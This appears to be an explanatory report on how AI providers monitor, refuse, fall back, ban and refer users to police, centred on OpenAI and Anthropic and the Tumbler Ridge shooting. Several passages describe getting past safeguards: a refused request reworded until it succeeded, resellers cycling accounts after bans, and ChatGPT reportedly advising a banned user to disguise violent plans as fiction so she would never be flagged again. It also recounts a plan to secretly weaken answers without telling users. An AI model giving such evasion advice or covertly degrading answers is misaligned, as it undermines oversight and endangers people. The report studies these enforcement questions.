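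A provider's own account can easily omit a case, as the Mexican breach shows. Anthropic's September report covers the months of the breach but does not mention it. The public might never have learned of Claude's part in the theft if Gambit had not published its research.

Providers publish some of their failures. In one surveillance case, Anthropic reports that Claude refused a request from a user linked to Chinese state security. The user then reworded it and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. Disclosing this failure makes the report more credible than a list of successes, but the company still decides which failures to include.

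Outside evidence sometimes supports part of a case. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) notes that Korean-language accounts seeking help with malware overlapped with activity that the security company Trellix had linked to attacks on diplomatic missions in South Korea. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. Such evidence can help establish that a group exists and what it does, but not when the provider's monitors first noticed the group or how quickly staff responded.

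A case is easier to check when the report includes technical details, such as network addresses or domain names that other companies can look for in their own records. Many cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report include these, but its report on GTG-1002 does not. Anthropic also withholds the names of institutions and countries in its biological cases because identifying the scientists could put them at risk, so outsiders cannot contact the institute in the chikungunya case to ask what the research was for.

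## Blocking, restricting and banning users

Most flags never lead to an investigation like the one into GTG-1002. Usually, the provider automatically stops one answer and leaves the account open. Stronger measures disrupt more of a customer's work, so providers mostly reserve them for repeated or severe misuse.

### Stopping an answer

When a classifier stops a request to one of Anthropic's newer models, the customer's software receives a normal response with a refusal label, not an error. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the label usually names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer should discard the part already received.

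OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an extra check, which can stop an answer, does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule. It advises people with legitimate work to try again with a narrower request, although attackers can also reword and retry.

Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no text, which makes repeated attempts to get past its classifiers cost money. These include refusals over biology and over help with building competing AI models. Anthropic chose categories in which it measures few false positives, and it does not charge for cyber refusals that arrive before any output. One refused prompt costs little, but the charges add up for someone who sends hundreds of variations. They also apply to legitimate users, such as a biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier.

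### Handing the request to a weaker model

Instead of refusing a flagged request, Anthropic often lets a less capable model answer it, so that legitimate users still get a response. Anthropic calls this a fallback. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the example of penetration testing, where Opus 4.8 may answer requests sent to Opus 5 or 5.5. The weaker model can do less damage with the same request, but a wrongly flagged user gets a somewhat worse answer. The checks also cover files and web search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger the switch.

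API customers have to turn on fallback, which lets another model take over after a refusal. They can name up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose one based on the type of refusal. In a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text the user has already seen. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to that model. Anthropic recognises the conversation by a hash and doesn't store the messages for this purpose.

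Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become rarer after the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic had also planned to "limit effectiveness" on requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison describes the outcry over this passage in the model's system card. Hiding the restriction gives attackers no signal to adapt to, but it also leaves honest customers unknowingly relying on answers that the provider has deliberately weakened. Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback.

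Even a visible switch between models can cause confusion. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the change in a separate log entry. Testers who read only the answers could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

### Warnings, questions and limits on access

If an account keeps triggering flags, the provider can act on the account as well as on each request. When an organisation's API requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI first returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model.

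Cloud companies may ask a customer for an explanation before restricting access. AWS does this by email, and a harmless business could lose access to Bedrock because nobody replied. Google employees can also contact a Vertex AI customer about flagged prompts.

OpenAI can also suspend a customer's access to its most cyber-capable models while it reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* mentions a seven-day restriction, which customers can ask support to lift early. Customers with zero data retention face the same restriction, and OpenAI also blocks their suspicious requests individually.

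Providers can also demand proof of identity. Dataconomy's *No ID, no AI* (2025) describes OpenAI's "Verified Organization" status, an ID check for API customers who want its advanced models. Okta, which sells sign-in software, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced checks on some new accounts, using a government ID and a live selfie. An ID gives the provider a way to recognise a banned person who returns, but it does not show what someone intends to do.

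A ban, unlike a temporary suspension, is meant to be permanent. The reasons OpenAI lists for closing accounts include child exploitation, fraud, facilitating violence and sharing API keys in breach of its terms. On its services for individuals, it typically warns the user or blocks the answer. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that it bans people for egregious behaviour "in a very limited set of circumstances".

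### When one account has thousands of users

Suppose one of a travel company's ten thousand end users asks its assistant for help creating malware. If the provider bans the company, it also cuts off 9,999 people who did nothing wrong. To act against only that user, the provider needs an identifier for them or the company's help in finding them.

Under its cyber rules, OpenAI may revoke access for a whole organisation if the customer sends no user identifiers. If the customer does send them, OpenAI may restrict only the affected user, after human review and warnings.

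For a high-confidence violation, OpenAI can completely block an end user's identifier from its models, and it says it cannot currently unblock one. The API customer could presumably restore a wrongly blocked user's access by issuing a new identifier, but a customer who did that freely would also restore access for users OpenAI had blocked for good reason.

Finding the user responsible can take a developer longer than the provider allows. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, the developer of an app with thousands of users asks how to respond to a warning. The developer had not screened every message because screening slowed the app down, and thought finding and fixing the problem might take more than 14 days. OpenAI now usually allows seven days for high-risk requests. The developer also feared losing the account's customised models.

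### Trusted access

Trusted access shifts the burden of a classifier's mistakes away from approved customers. The provider checks them in advance and then loosens the safeguards for them, so a customer such as a security team doesn't have to justify each request.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks on systems and exploit development. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains why the second tier needs a different model. On an internal test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent with standard safeguards and 2 per cent with Blue access. Blue removes the classifiers around the model, but the model itself still refuses most of these requests. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, and it responded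 to 95 per cent. The test did not measure the quality of the answers.

By November 2026, OpenAI applied these rules:

| Models | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
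| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue customers do not have a version of Astra with looser safeguards, although OpenAI's September results for Astra included a test with Blue access. OpenAI says it is working on extending those safeguards to them.

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. Individuals, who can apply only for Blue, must also prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The key matters because anyone who took over a vetted account would also get its looser safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber customers must list in advance the network addresses they will send requests from.

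Customers may not resell Daybreak or build it into products for their own users, whom OpenAI has not vetted. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an exception for approved partners, which can use the models in security products and services. OpenAI then depends on the partner to control who benefits.

Monitoring continues after approval. Daybreak does not include zero data retention, and a customer with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated pattern search, before using GPT-6 Cyber. The looser safeguards apply only to the staff or projects for which an administrator has enabled them, which limits what a careless or malicious employee elsewhere in the company can do.

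Vetting establishes who the customer is, but not whether the owner of a target system has agreed to an attack. OpenAI requires customers by contract to have the owner's permission. The case of the ShinyHunters attacker, who claimed to have earned bug bounties, suggests that an applicant with a real record in security could still misuse the access.

Anthropic applies the same idea by releasing one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to general users and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. At release in September 2026, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos through one verification programme, and Anthropic planned to offer access for cybersecurity work through another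 soon afterwards.

Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to scan a company's code and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use the product without being vetted for Mythos, because it limits the model to this task.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, which makes vetting customers more important. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule lets its monitors keep searching vetted customers' requests for patterns.

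### What the ban figures show

Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. Its earlier figures come from Anthropic (2025) for late 2024 and Anthropic (2025) for the first half of 2025:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
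| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |

The percentages are approximate, partly because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

The last column is not an error rate, because more than 96 per cent of bans led to no appeal. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least about 0.12 per cent of bans in late 2025 were wrong, but the true share could be much higher. Some users who did not appeal knew they had broken the rules, while others may have missed the notice, given up or opened another account.

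The published figures do not show what share of mistaken bans the 1,700 reversals corrected. If 0.2 per cent of the 1.45 million bans were mistaken (2,900), the reversals would have corrected more than half of them. If 2 per cent were mistaken (29,000), the reversals would have corrected only about 6 per cent.

The reversal rate among appeals is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a low rate could mean that the bans were sound or that reviewers approved them without looking closely. A provider could check by having people who had no part in the original decisions review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

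The figures also don't give a false-positive rate for harmless users, which would require knowing how many harmless accounts Anthropic has. They don't measure misuse alone, because the latest total can include accounts that Anthropic closed for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude from an unsupported country. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so the rise in late 2025 may reflect more misuse, better detection or a drive against resellers.

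### Wrongly banned users and their appeals

To appeal an OpenAI ban, a user normally follows a link in the notice or fills in a form. OpenAI asks for account details and an explanation of why the user thinks the decision was wrong. It does not promise to restore the account, and its instructions give no deadline for its reply.

An API customer may struggle to explain the activity that led to a ban. If one of its thousands of end users triggered the ban, the customer has to find the exchange before it can say whether the flag was false. A detailed notice would help, but naming the exact signal behind a ban would also show an attacker what to avoid next time.

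No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence". It wants everyone who appeals to get a real review, a reason and a way to regain access. Neither the campaign's evidence nor Anthropic's totals can show how often appeals fail people who did nothing wrong.

Delay in reviewing a ban especially harms businesses, because a ban stops their products as well as their own use of the model. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately*, a 2026 blog post, cites reports of whole companies losing access to Claude and warns that appeals, administrators' controls and billing may not be coordinated when this happens. A short suspension followed by a prompt review would limit the damage from a mistaken flag, but it would also let some malicious customers back in sooner.

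### What a ban achieves if people return

A banned user can often open another account, as the attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada did with ChatGPT. The ban may still help if getting back in takes enough time.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) model this idea in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs is about an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

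The developer hires testers to get harmful requests past its safeguards and records how long they take. When a tester would have lost the account, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty instead of banning them, because real bans would leave testers less time to look for weaknesses and make the results erratic. To determine how large the penalty should be, a second group of testers tries to get around the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

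The model uses three quantities:

- r = the number of harmful requests that the user gets answered
- Q = the number of such requests the user would make each day without safeguards
- E(r) = the days spent getting past the safeguards to have r requests answered

Without safeguards, the user needs r ÷ Q days. With them, the same progress takes r ÷ Q + E(r) days. If p(t) is the chance of success after t days, then:

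- p with safeguards, at r ÷ Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, at r ÷ Q days

The safeguards in this model do not make the task impossible. They move each level of success to a later date, and the risk falls because some people give up before then. To estimate the remaining risk, the developer needs to know how long people are willing to keep trying:

- Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) describes how the time people invest varies. The developer then calculates the risk with no assistant and subtracts it to get the risk the assistant adds.

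For an illustration with invented numbers, take a project that needs 200 harmful requests, each with a 2 per cent chance of a ban. The user can expect 200 × 0.02 = 4 bans. If the user would otherwise make five requests a day, the work itself takes 40 days:

| Time to regain access | Expected delay from bans | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 44 days |
| 14 days | 56 days | 96 days |

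Someone prepared to spend 60 days would probably finish in the first case and give up in the second. The monitor is equally accurate in both, so the difference is due entirely to how hard it is to return after a ban.

The calculation assumes that every request has the same independent chance of triggering a ban, and that the user loses no progress when banned. It also assumes that the user always comes back, starts each new account with a clean record and does nothing while waiting. Four bans is an average, and about 9 per cent of such users would get no more than one.

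Some of these assumptions favour the attacker. A provider that recognises the new account can ban the user again sooner than a 2 per cent chance per request would suggest. The assumption about waiting favours the provider, because a user with several accounts ready can move to the next one immediately, and another company's model may work just as well.

Resellers can reduce the delay caused by a ban to almost nothing. Okta examined a service called Poison Claude, which had about 880 users in 2026 and sold access to Claude for 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. The service collected accounts with free credits and sent each customer's request through one of them. If the provider bans that account, the reseller can use another, and the customer may not notice.

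Okta recommends that providers require passkeys, sign-in credentials tied to a device, for new accounts. It sells products that support passkeys, so it has an interest in the advice. Okta says passkeys would not stop a determined person from opening one account, but would make it too expensive to create accounts in bulk. In the model, this would increase E(r) by making replacement accounts scarcer.

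Clymer and colleagues also use delay to work out how quickly a developer must repair its safeguards. In one simulation, the safeguards suddenly stop working when a universal jailbreak appears. The risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit because novices still need time to carry out their projects, so a developer that can fix the problem within one month has time to spare. The three-month figure depends on example settings, though, and the researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

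If a repair fails, the developer can restrict the model for everyone. This stops even people who have evaded every ban, but legitimate customers lose access too. Something similar happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, though the cause was US export controls rather than a failed safety test. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 after two weeks, once the government had relaxed the controls.

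The argument that bans delay misuse is weakest when a user needs only a few answers. If each request carries a 2 per cent chance of a ban, a user who needs three answers has a 94 per cent chance of getting them all before being banned.

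## When a provider reports a user to the police

A ban keeps a user away from the model but doesn't protect anyone the user has threatened. The provider can also report the user to the police on its own initiative, which is called a referral. Referrals became a public issue in February 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that eight months earlier it had banned a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Canada, but had not told the police.

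### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

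On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, and it shared that with the police too. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return had missed her.

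OpenAI therefore failed in two ways. In June 2025 the software flagged the account, but staff decided not to refer the user to the police, so a better classifier would not have changed the outcome. Later, the company did not know that the second account belonged to someone it had already banned.

In September 2026, the US magazine Mother Jones published what it says are extracts from the conversations. According to Global News, the magazine reported that OpenAI banned the first account because Van Rootselaar had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to present violence as fiction and leave out real places so that she would "never get flagged again". If the extracts are accurate, ChatGPT gave a banned user advice on avoiding OpenAI's monitoring. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* reports that OpenAI did not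 respond to requests for comment on the article.

### What OpenAI's staff reportedly argued about

OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the human review, the ban, the lack of a referral and the second account. Most of what is known about the debate inside the company comes from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on people familiar with the matter.

The Journal first reported in February that OpenAI staff had debated a referral to the police. According to Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), which summarises the Journal's account, about a dozen employees looked at the activity, some wanted to contact the Canadian police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson PC is a law firm that was seeking clients among the victims' families, but TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) also relays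 the Journal's report of the debate.

A second Journal article, in May, described the decision as part of a wider dispute. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff from several departments went through about ten cases to work out criteria for referrals. The investigators wanted to contact the authorities far more often than the then-usual 15 to 30 times a year, while the legal team argued for more privacy.

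Two of the cases concerned school shootings. OpenAI referred a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning one. It did not refer a teenager in Texas who spent hours using ChatGPT to role-play an attack on his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. By the time of the article, the employees knew of no violence by the Texas teenager.

### If she had used another company's app

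Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs itself. A referral would have been harder if she had typed the same messages into a product built on OpenAI's API, such as the travel company's assistant. OpenAI would have seen the messages, but at most a hashed code for the user. It could have told the police that somebody using a travel app had described a shooting, but only the travel company might have known who that person was.

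OpenAI would then have had to ask its customer for the user's name, or give the police the customer's name and let them ask. Either step takes time in an emergency. The customer could also refer the user to the police itself, since it can see the exchange and may know the user, but few travel companies employ anyone trained to judge whether a threat is serious.

Reviewers would also have had less information. Without identifiers, they could not have separated one end user's messages from everyone else's, and a zero-retention agreement might have left them with only the flagged content. OpenAI also could not have searched its records for a name from the news, which is apparently how it found the second ChatGPT account. It would have needed the travel company's help to find another account in the travel app.

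### A looser test for referrals

O'Leary wrote the letter to Solomon two days after OpenAI met with Canadian ministers. She said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account "today", and she described what had changed.

OpenAI's test for referring a user to the police is nearly the same as before. Edelson PC quotes the old policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the policy that OpenAI published in April 2026 still refers to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. But staff now need less evidence, and can make a referral even if the user has not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack.

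This change could matter a great deal in a case like Van Rootselaar's. If the Mother Jones extracts are accurate, she had named a target, but perhaps not a date. Reviewers using a test that required a complete plan could reasonably have concluded that nothing was about to happen.

OpenAI had started to revise its criteria several months before the letter, so probably before the attack. The letter does not mention any attempt at that time to review accounts OpenAI had already closed, and looser criteria would not affect those cases unless someone looked at them again. By September, OpenAI had undertaken a review of past cases, according to a statement from Solomon's office published in Narcity.

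In the letter, OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police, and it now deals directly with the RCMP's cybercrime centre. The company also committed to getting better at detecting banned users who return, starting with the most dangerous, and to checking periodically whether its automated systems flag violence at the right level. It gave no measure of success for either of these two commitments, so an outsider can't tell whether the system that missed the second account would now catch a similar one.

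Solomon had trouble checking OpenAI's work. On 10 April he said the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, had gained access to all of the company's protocols (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). Three weeks later he said the institute was still settling what it would receive. In Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, he calls OpenAI's enforcement threshold a "black box".

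OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes a 2025 statement that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. OpenAI directs these users to crisis services instead.

OpenAI has also added responses that do not involve the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a notice about signs of acute distress, though they cannot read the conversations. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, and plans to tell the parents if the user is a teenager.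 According to the same article, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, found that the teen version of ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

These rules are specific to OpenAI. Google's abuse monitoring rules for the Gemini API cover emails, suspensions and account closures, but give no threshold for calling the police. Anthropic has described sharing technical indicators with the authorities to expose networks that copy its models, which is a different task from deciding whether one person's threat is real.

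### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At that rate, it would make over 800 in a year, more than 25 times the higher of the Journal's two figures for earlier years. The comparison is rough because the Journal's figures come from unnamed sources, who may have counted referrals differently.

OpenAI says its referrals to police are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries' police received them, how many led to arrests, or how many users they came from. Without the outcomes, readers cannot tell from the number of referrals whether OpenAI is now finding more dangerous people or reporting more harmless ones.

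OpenAI linked its claim to news reports on two cases. In one, a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt.

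The other report, by a Florida television station, concerns a stalking case in South Palm Beach, apparently that of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst who lived there. According to court records reported in IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*, Zhou told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend "by the end of this month". He described waiting for her with flowers in her gym's car park. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and federal agents gave his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone. The judge gave him eight years of probation without entering a conviction.

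If the second case is Zhou's, neither case can be one of the 200. Zhou was already under arrest in May, and the Brazilian's 54 days in custody must have begun around 20 June. The cases show what a referral can lead to, but they are not evidence about the quarter OpenAI described.

The known decisions compare as follows:

| User | What OpenAI saw | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student in Tennessee | Apparent planning of a school shooting | Referral | Not published |
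| Teenager in Texas | Role-play of an attack on his school, with a map and photos of himself with a gun | No referral | No violence known to staff by May 2026 |
| Jesse Van Rootselaar | Descriptions of gun violence over several days | Ban in June 2025, no referral | Eight people killed in February 2026 |
| Darren Zhou | A named victim, a place, a method and a deadline | Referral to the FBI | Guilty plea and eight years of probation |
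| Farmer in Brazil | Alleged plans to kill his son and attack police | Referral to the FBI | 54 days in custody; he denies guilt |

Zhou's messages would have met even a strict test, since they covered the target, means and timing. The case also shows how slow a referral can be. Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend* reports that his messages about his ex-girlfriend began in March. If he set his deadline that month, it passed before the sheriff's office had the records. The published accounts don't show how much of the delay was OpenAI's and how much the FBI's.

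A deputy who reviewed the records police received in Zhou's case said that they contained Zhou's messages but none of the chatbot's replies. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains of the same omission. The replies can change the meaning of a message. In the Texas case, for example, an officer who read only the boy's side would not have known that ChatGPT was playing along and suggesting where to enter the building.

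OpenAI's other published figures count requests it receives from the authorities. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, one of which led to a disclosure. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including a breakdown of referrals or their results.

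### What US law permits

US law lets a provider report a threat of violence but generally doesn't require it to. The Stored Communications Act, the main federal law on this subject, bars the companies it covers from disclosing what their users have written, with some exceptions. One exception allows disclosure in an emergency, when a company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the disclosure cannot wait.

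The exception permits a provider to report a user but does not require it. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Zhou case, adds that the Act sets no specific safety standard, so each company sets its own threshold.

Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. In December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her finding concerns what OpenAI had proved in a dispute over whether to keep chat logs secret, so it does not settle the question for other courts. If the Act does not apply, a provider does not need its emergency exception, and the main limits on referrals would be other privacy laws and the provider's promises to its users.

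A duty to warn would require providers to make reports that they are otherwise only permitted to make. The best-known example is *Tarasoff*, in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later did so. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Huxiu's article compares OpenAI's position with the therapist's. Both depend on people speaking freely, and someone who fears being reported may hide the thoughts that would have revealed the danger.

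The comparison has limits because a therapist knows the patient, is trained to assess danger and can ask another question, while OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger, one of hundreds of millions of users. Zhou threatened a particular woman, whom the police could find and protect. Van Rootselaar reportedly talked about a mall and then attacked a school, so a warning to the mall would not have reached the school. A duty to tell the police might have helped, because they could have investigated her.

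### New laws in Canada and the United States

Bill C-34, which Canada's government introduced in June 2026, would create a regulator and be among the first Canadian laws to put safety duties directly on companies that run chatbots. These companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot produces harmful content, and have a protocol for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* puts the maximum penalty for breaches at $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and for offences at $20 million or 5 per cent.

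A protocol for cases involving violence could include calling the police, but the bill leaves important details to later regulations. It also does not require companies to search for harmful content, so a company that monitors conversations, as OpenAI does, could face greater accountability than one that does not.

The bill covers chatbots that are open to the public in Canada and can simulate a lasting human relationship, so it may not reach every product built on an API. In *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the Canadian law firm Osler expects the definition to extend to assistants in many other digital services, but probably not to those a company provides only for its own staff. The travel company might therefore have duties under the bill for its public assistant, depending on how the authorities interpret "capable of" simulating such a relationship.

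None of this will take effect soon. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* cites officials who expected the bill to take about a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. That would put the regulator in place around the end of 2028. The bill had not become law by late September 2026.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had asked for, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). She has since asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies and the people who run them can be held responsible. In CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), law professor Robert Diab argues that this change is unnecessary because existing offences would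 be enough once C-34 gives AI companies clear legal duties.

In the United States, several states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and Osler finds that the Canadian definition resembles those of California and Washington. The French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that eight states took legal action against OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT harms users, particularly teenagers, and want orders that would change how it works. Their complaint concerns ChatGPT's effect on users rather than when OpenAI should report them to the police.

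### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits directly concern whether OpenAI should have reported the user to the police. Families had filed seven by May 2026. By September, Point.md's *Autoritățile din Columbia Britanică au dat în judecată OpenAI*, citing the BBC, counted more than 30 from families, victims and witnesses. British Columbia sued that same month in a federal court in California, and a school district is also a plaintiff.

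British Columbia accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports the province's claim that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by following its reviewers' advice to contact the RCMP. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, among other costs, and wants the court to make the company change how it handles conversations that may lead to violence.

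Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had apologised in April. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert the police to the account it had banned. Even with the apology, the plaintiffs still have to establish negligence by showing that OpenAI owed them a duty and that its failure to act contributed to the deaths.

In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Corley rejected OpenAI's three arguments for keeping the chat logs secret: the RCMP's investigation, the Stored Communications Act and privacy law in British Columbia. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the press had already published many of the conversations. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) gives 8 December as the date for filing the complaints without most of their redactions. Instructions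 for making explosives or other weapons will stay redacted.

The unsealed documents could show how specific Van Rootselaar's plans were when OpenAI's staff read them, and how ChatGPT replied. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes Corley as calling ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue". A jury could find ChatGPT's answers harmful and still accept the decision not to call the police, or the reverse.

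### Where to draw the line

The teenager in Texas shows why the threshold is hard to set. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of his school and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing, and as far as OpenAI's staff know he has hurt nobody. He may only have had a disturbing fantasy, or been dangerous and changed his mind. A threshold low enough to include Van Rootselaar would almost certainly include the teenager too, along with many people who were writing fiction or venting after a bad day. Because planned attacks are so rare, most of the people added by a lower threshold would be harmless, just as most flags are false.

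OpenAI originally defended itself by arguing that mistaken referrals also do harm. According to Shankar, in *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting*, the company warned that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy. An unexpected police visit can frighten a whole family, and a user in a mental health crisis may react badly. People who expect such a visit may also stop confiding in the chatbot, though nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

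Police can investigate a referral before they approach the user. In Zhou's case, deputies first checked on his former girlfriend, who showed them threatening messages he had sent her directly, so they had independent evidence before they arrested him. But a provider cannot control what the police do with its report, and the Brazilian case shows that the report may end up with a police force in another country.

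In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist raises a broader objection to a legal duty to report. He argues that a conversation with a chatbot resembles a private message more than a public post. An earlier Canadian bill on online harms excluded private messages and did not require companies to search for most kinds of harmful content. Its drafters added those protections after people objected to a previous plan that encouraged monitoring and quick reports to the police. Geist argues that a duty to find dangerous users in private conversations would bring back the approach the public had rejected.

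This objection is strongest against a duty to search. OpenAI had already searched, and its staff had read Van Rootselaar's messages, so a rule about what to do next would not have required new monitoring in her case. Such a rule would still have meant sending a private conversation to the state, which can arrest people. It might also have given other companies a reason to monitor less, a concern Javadi and colleagues raised about cloud companies in 2020.

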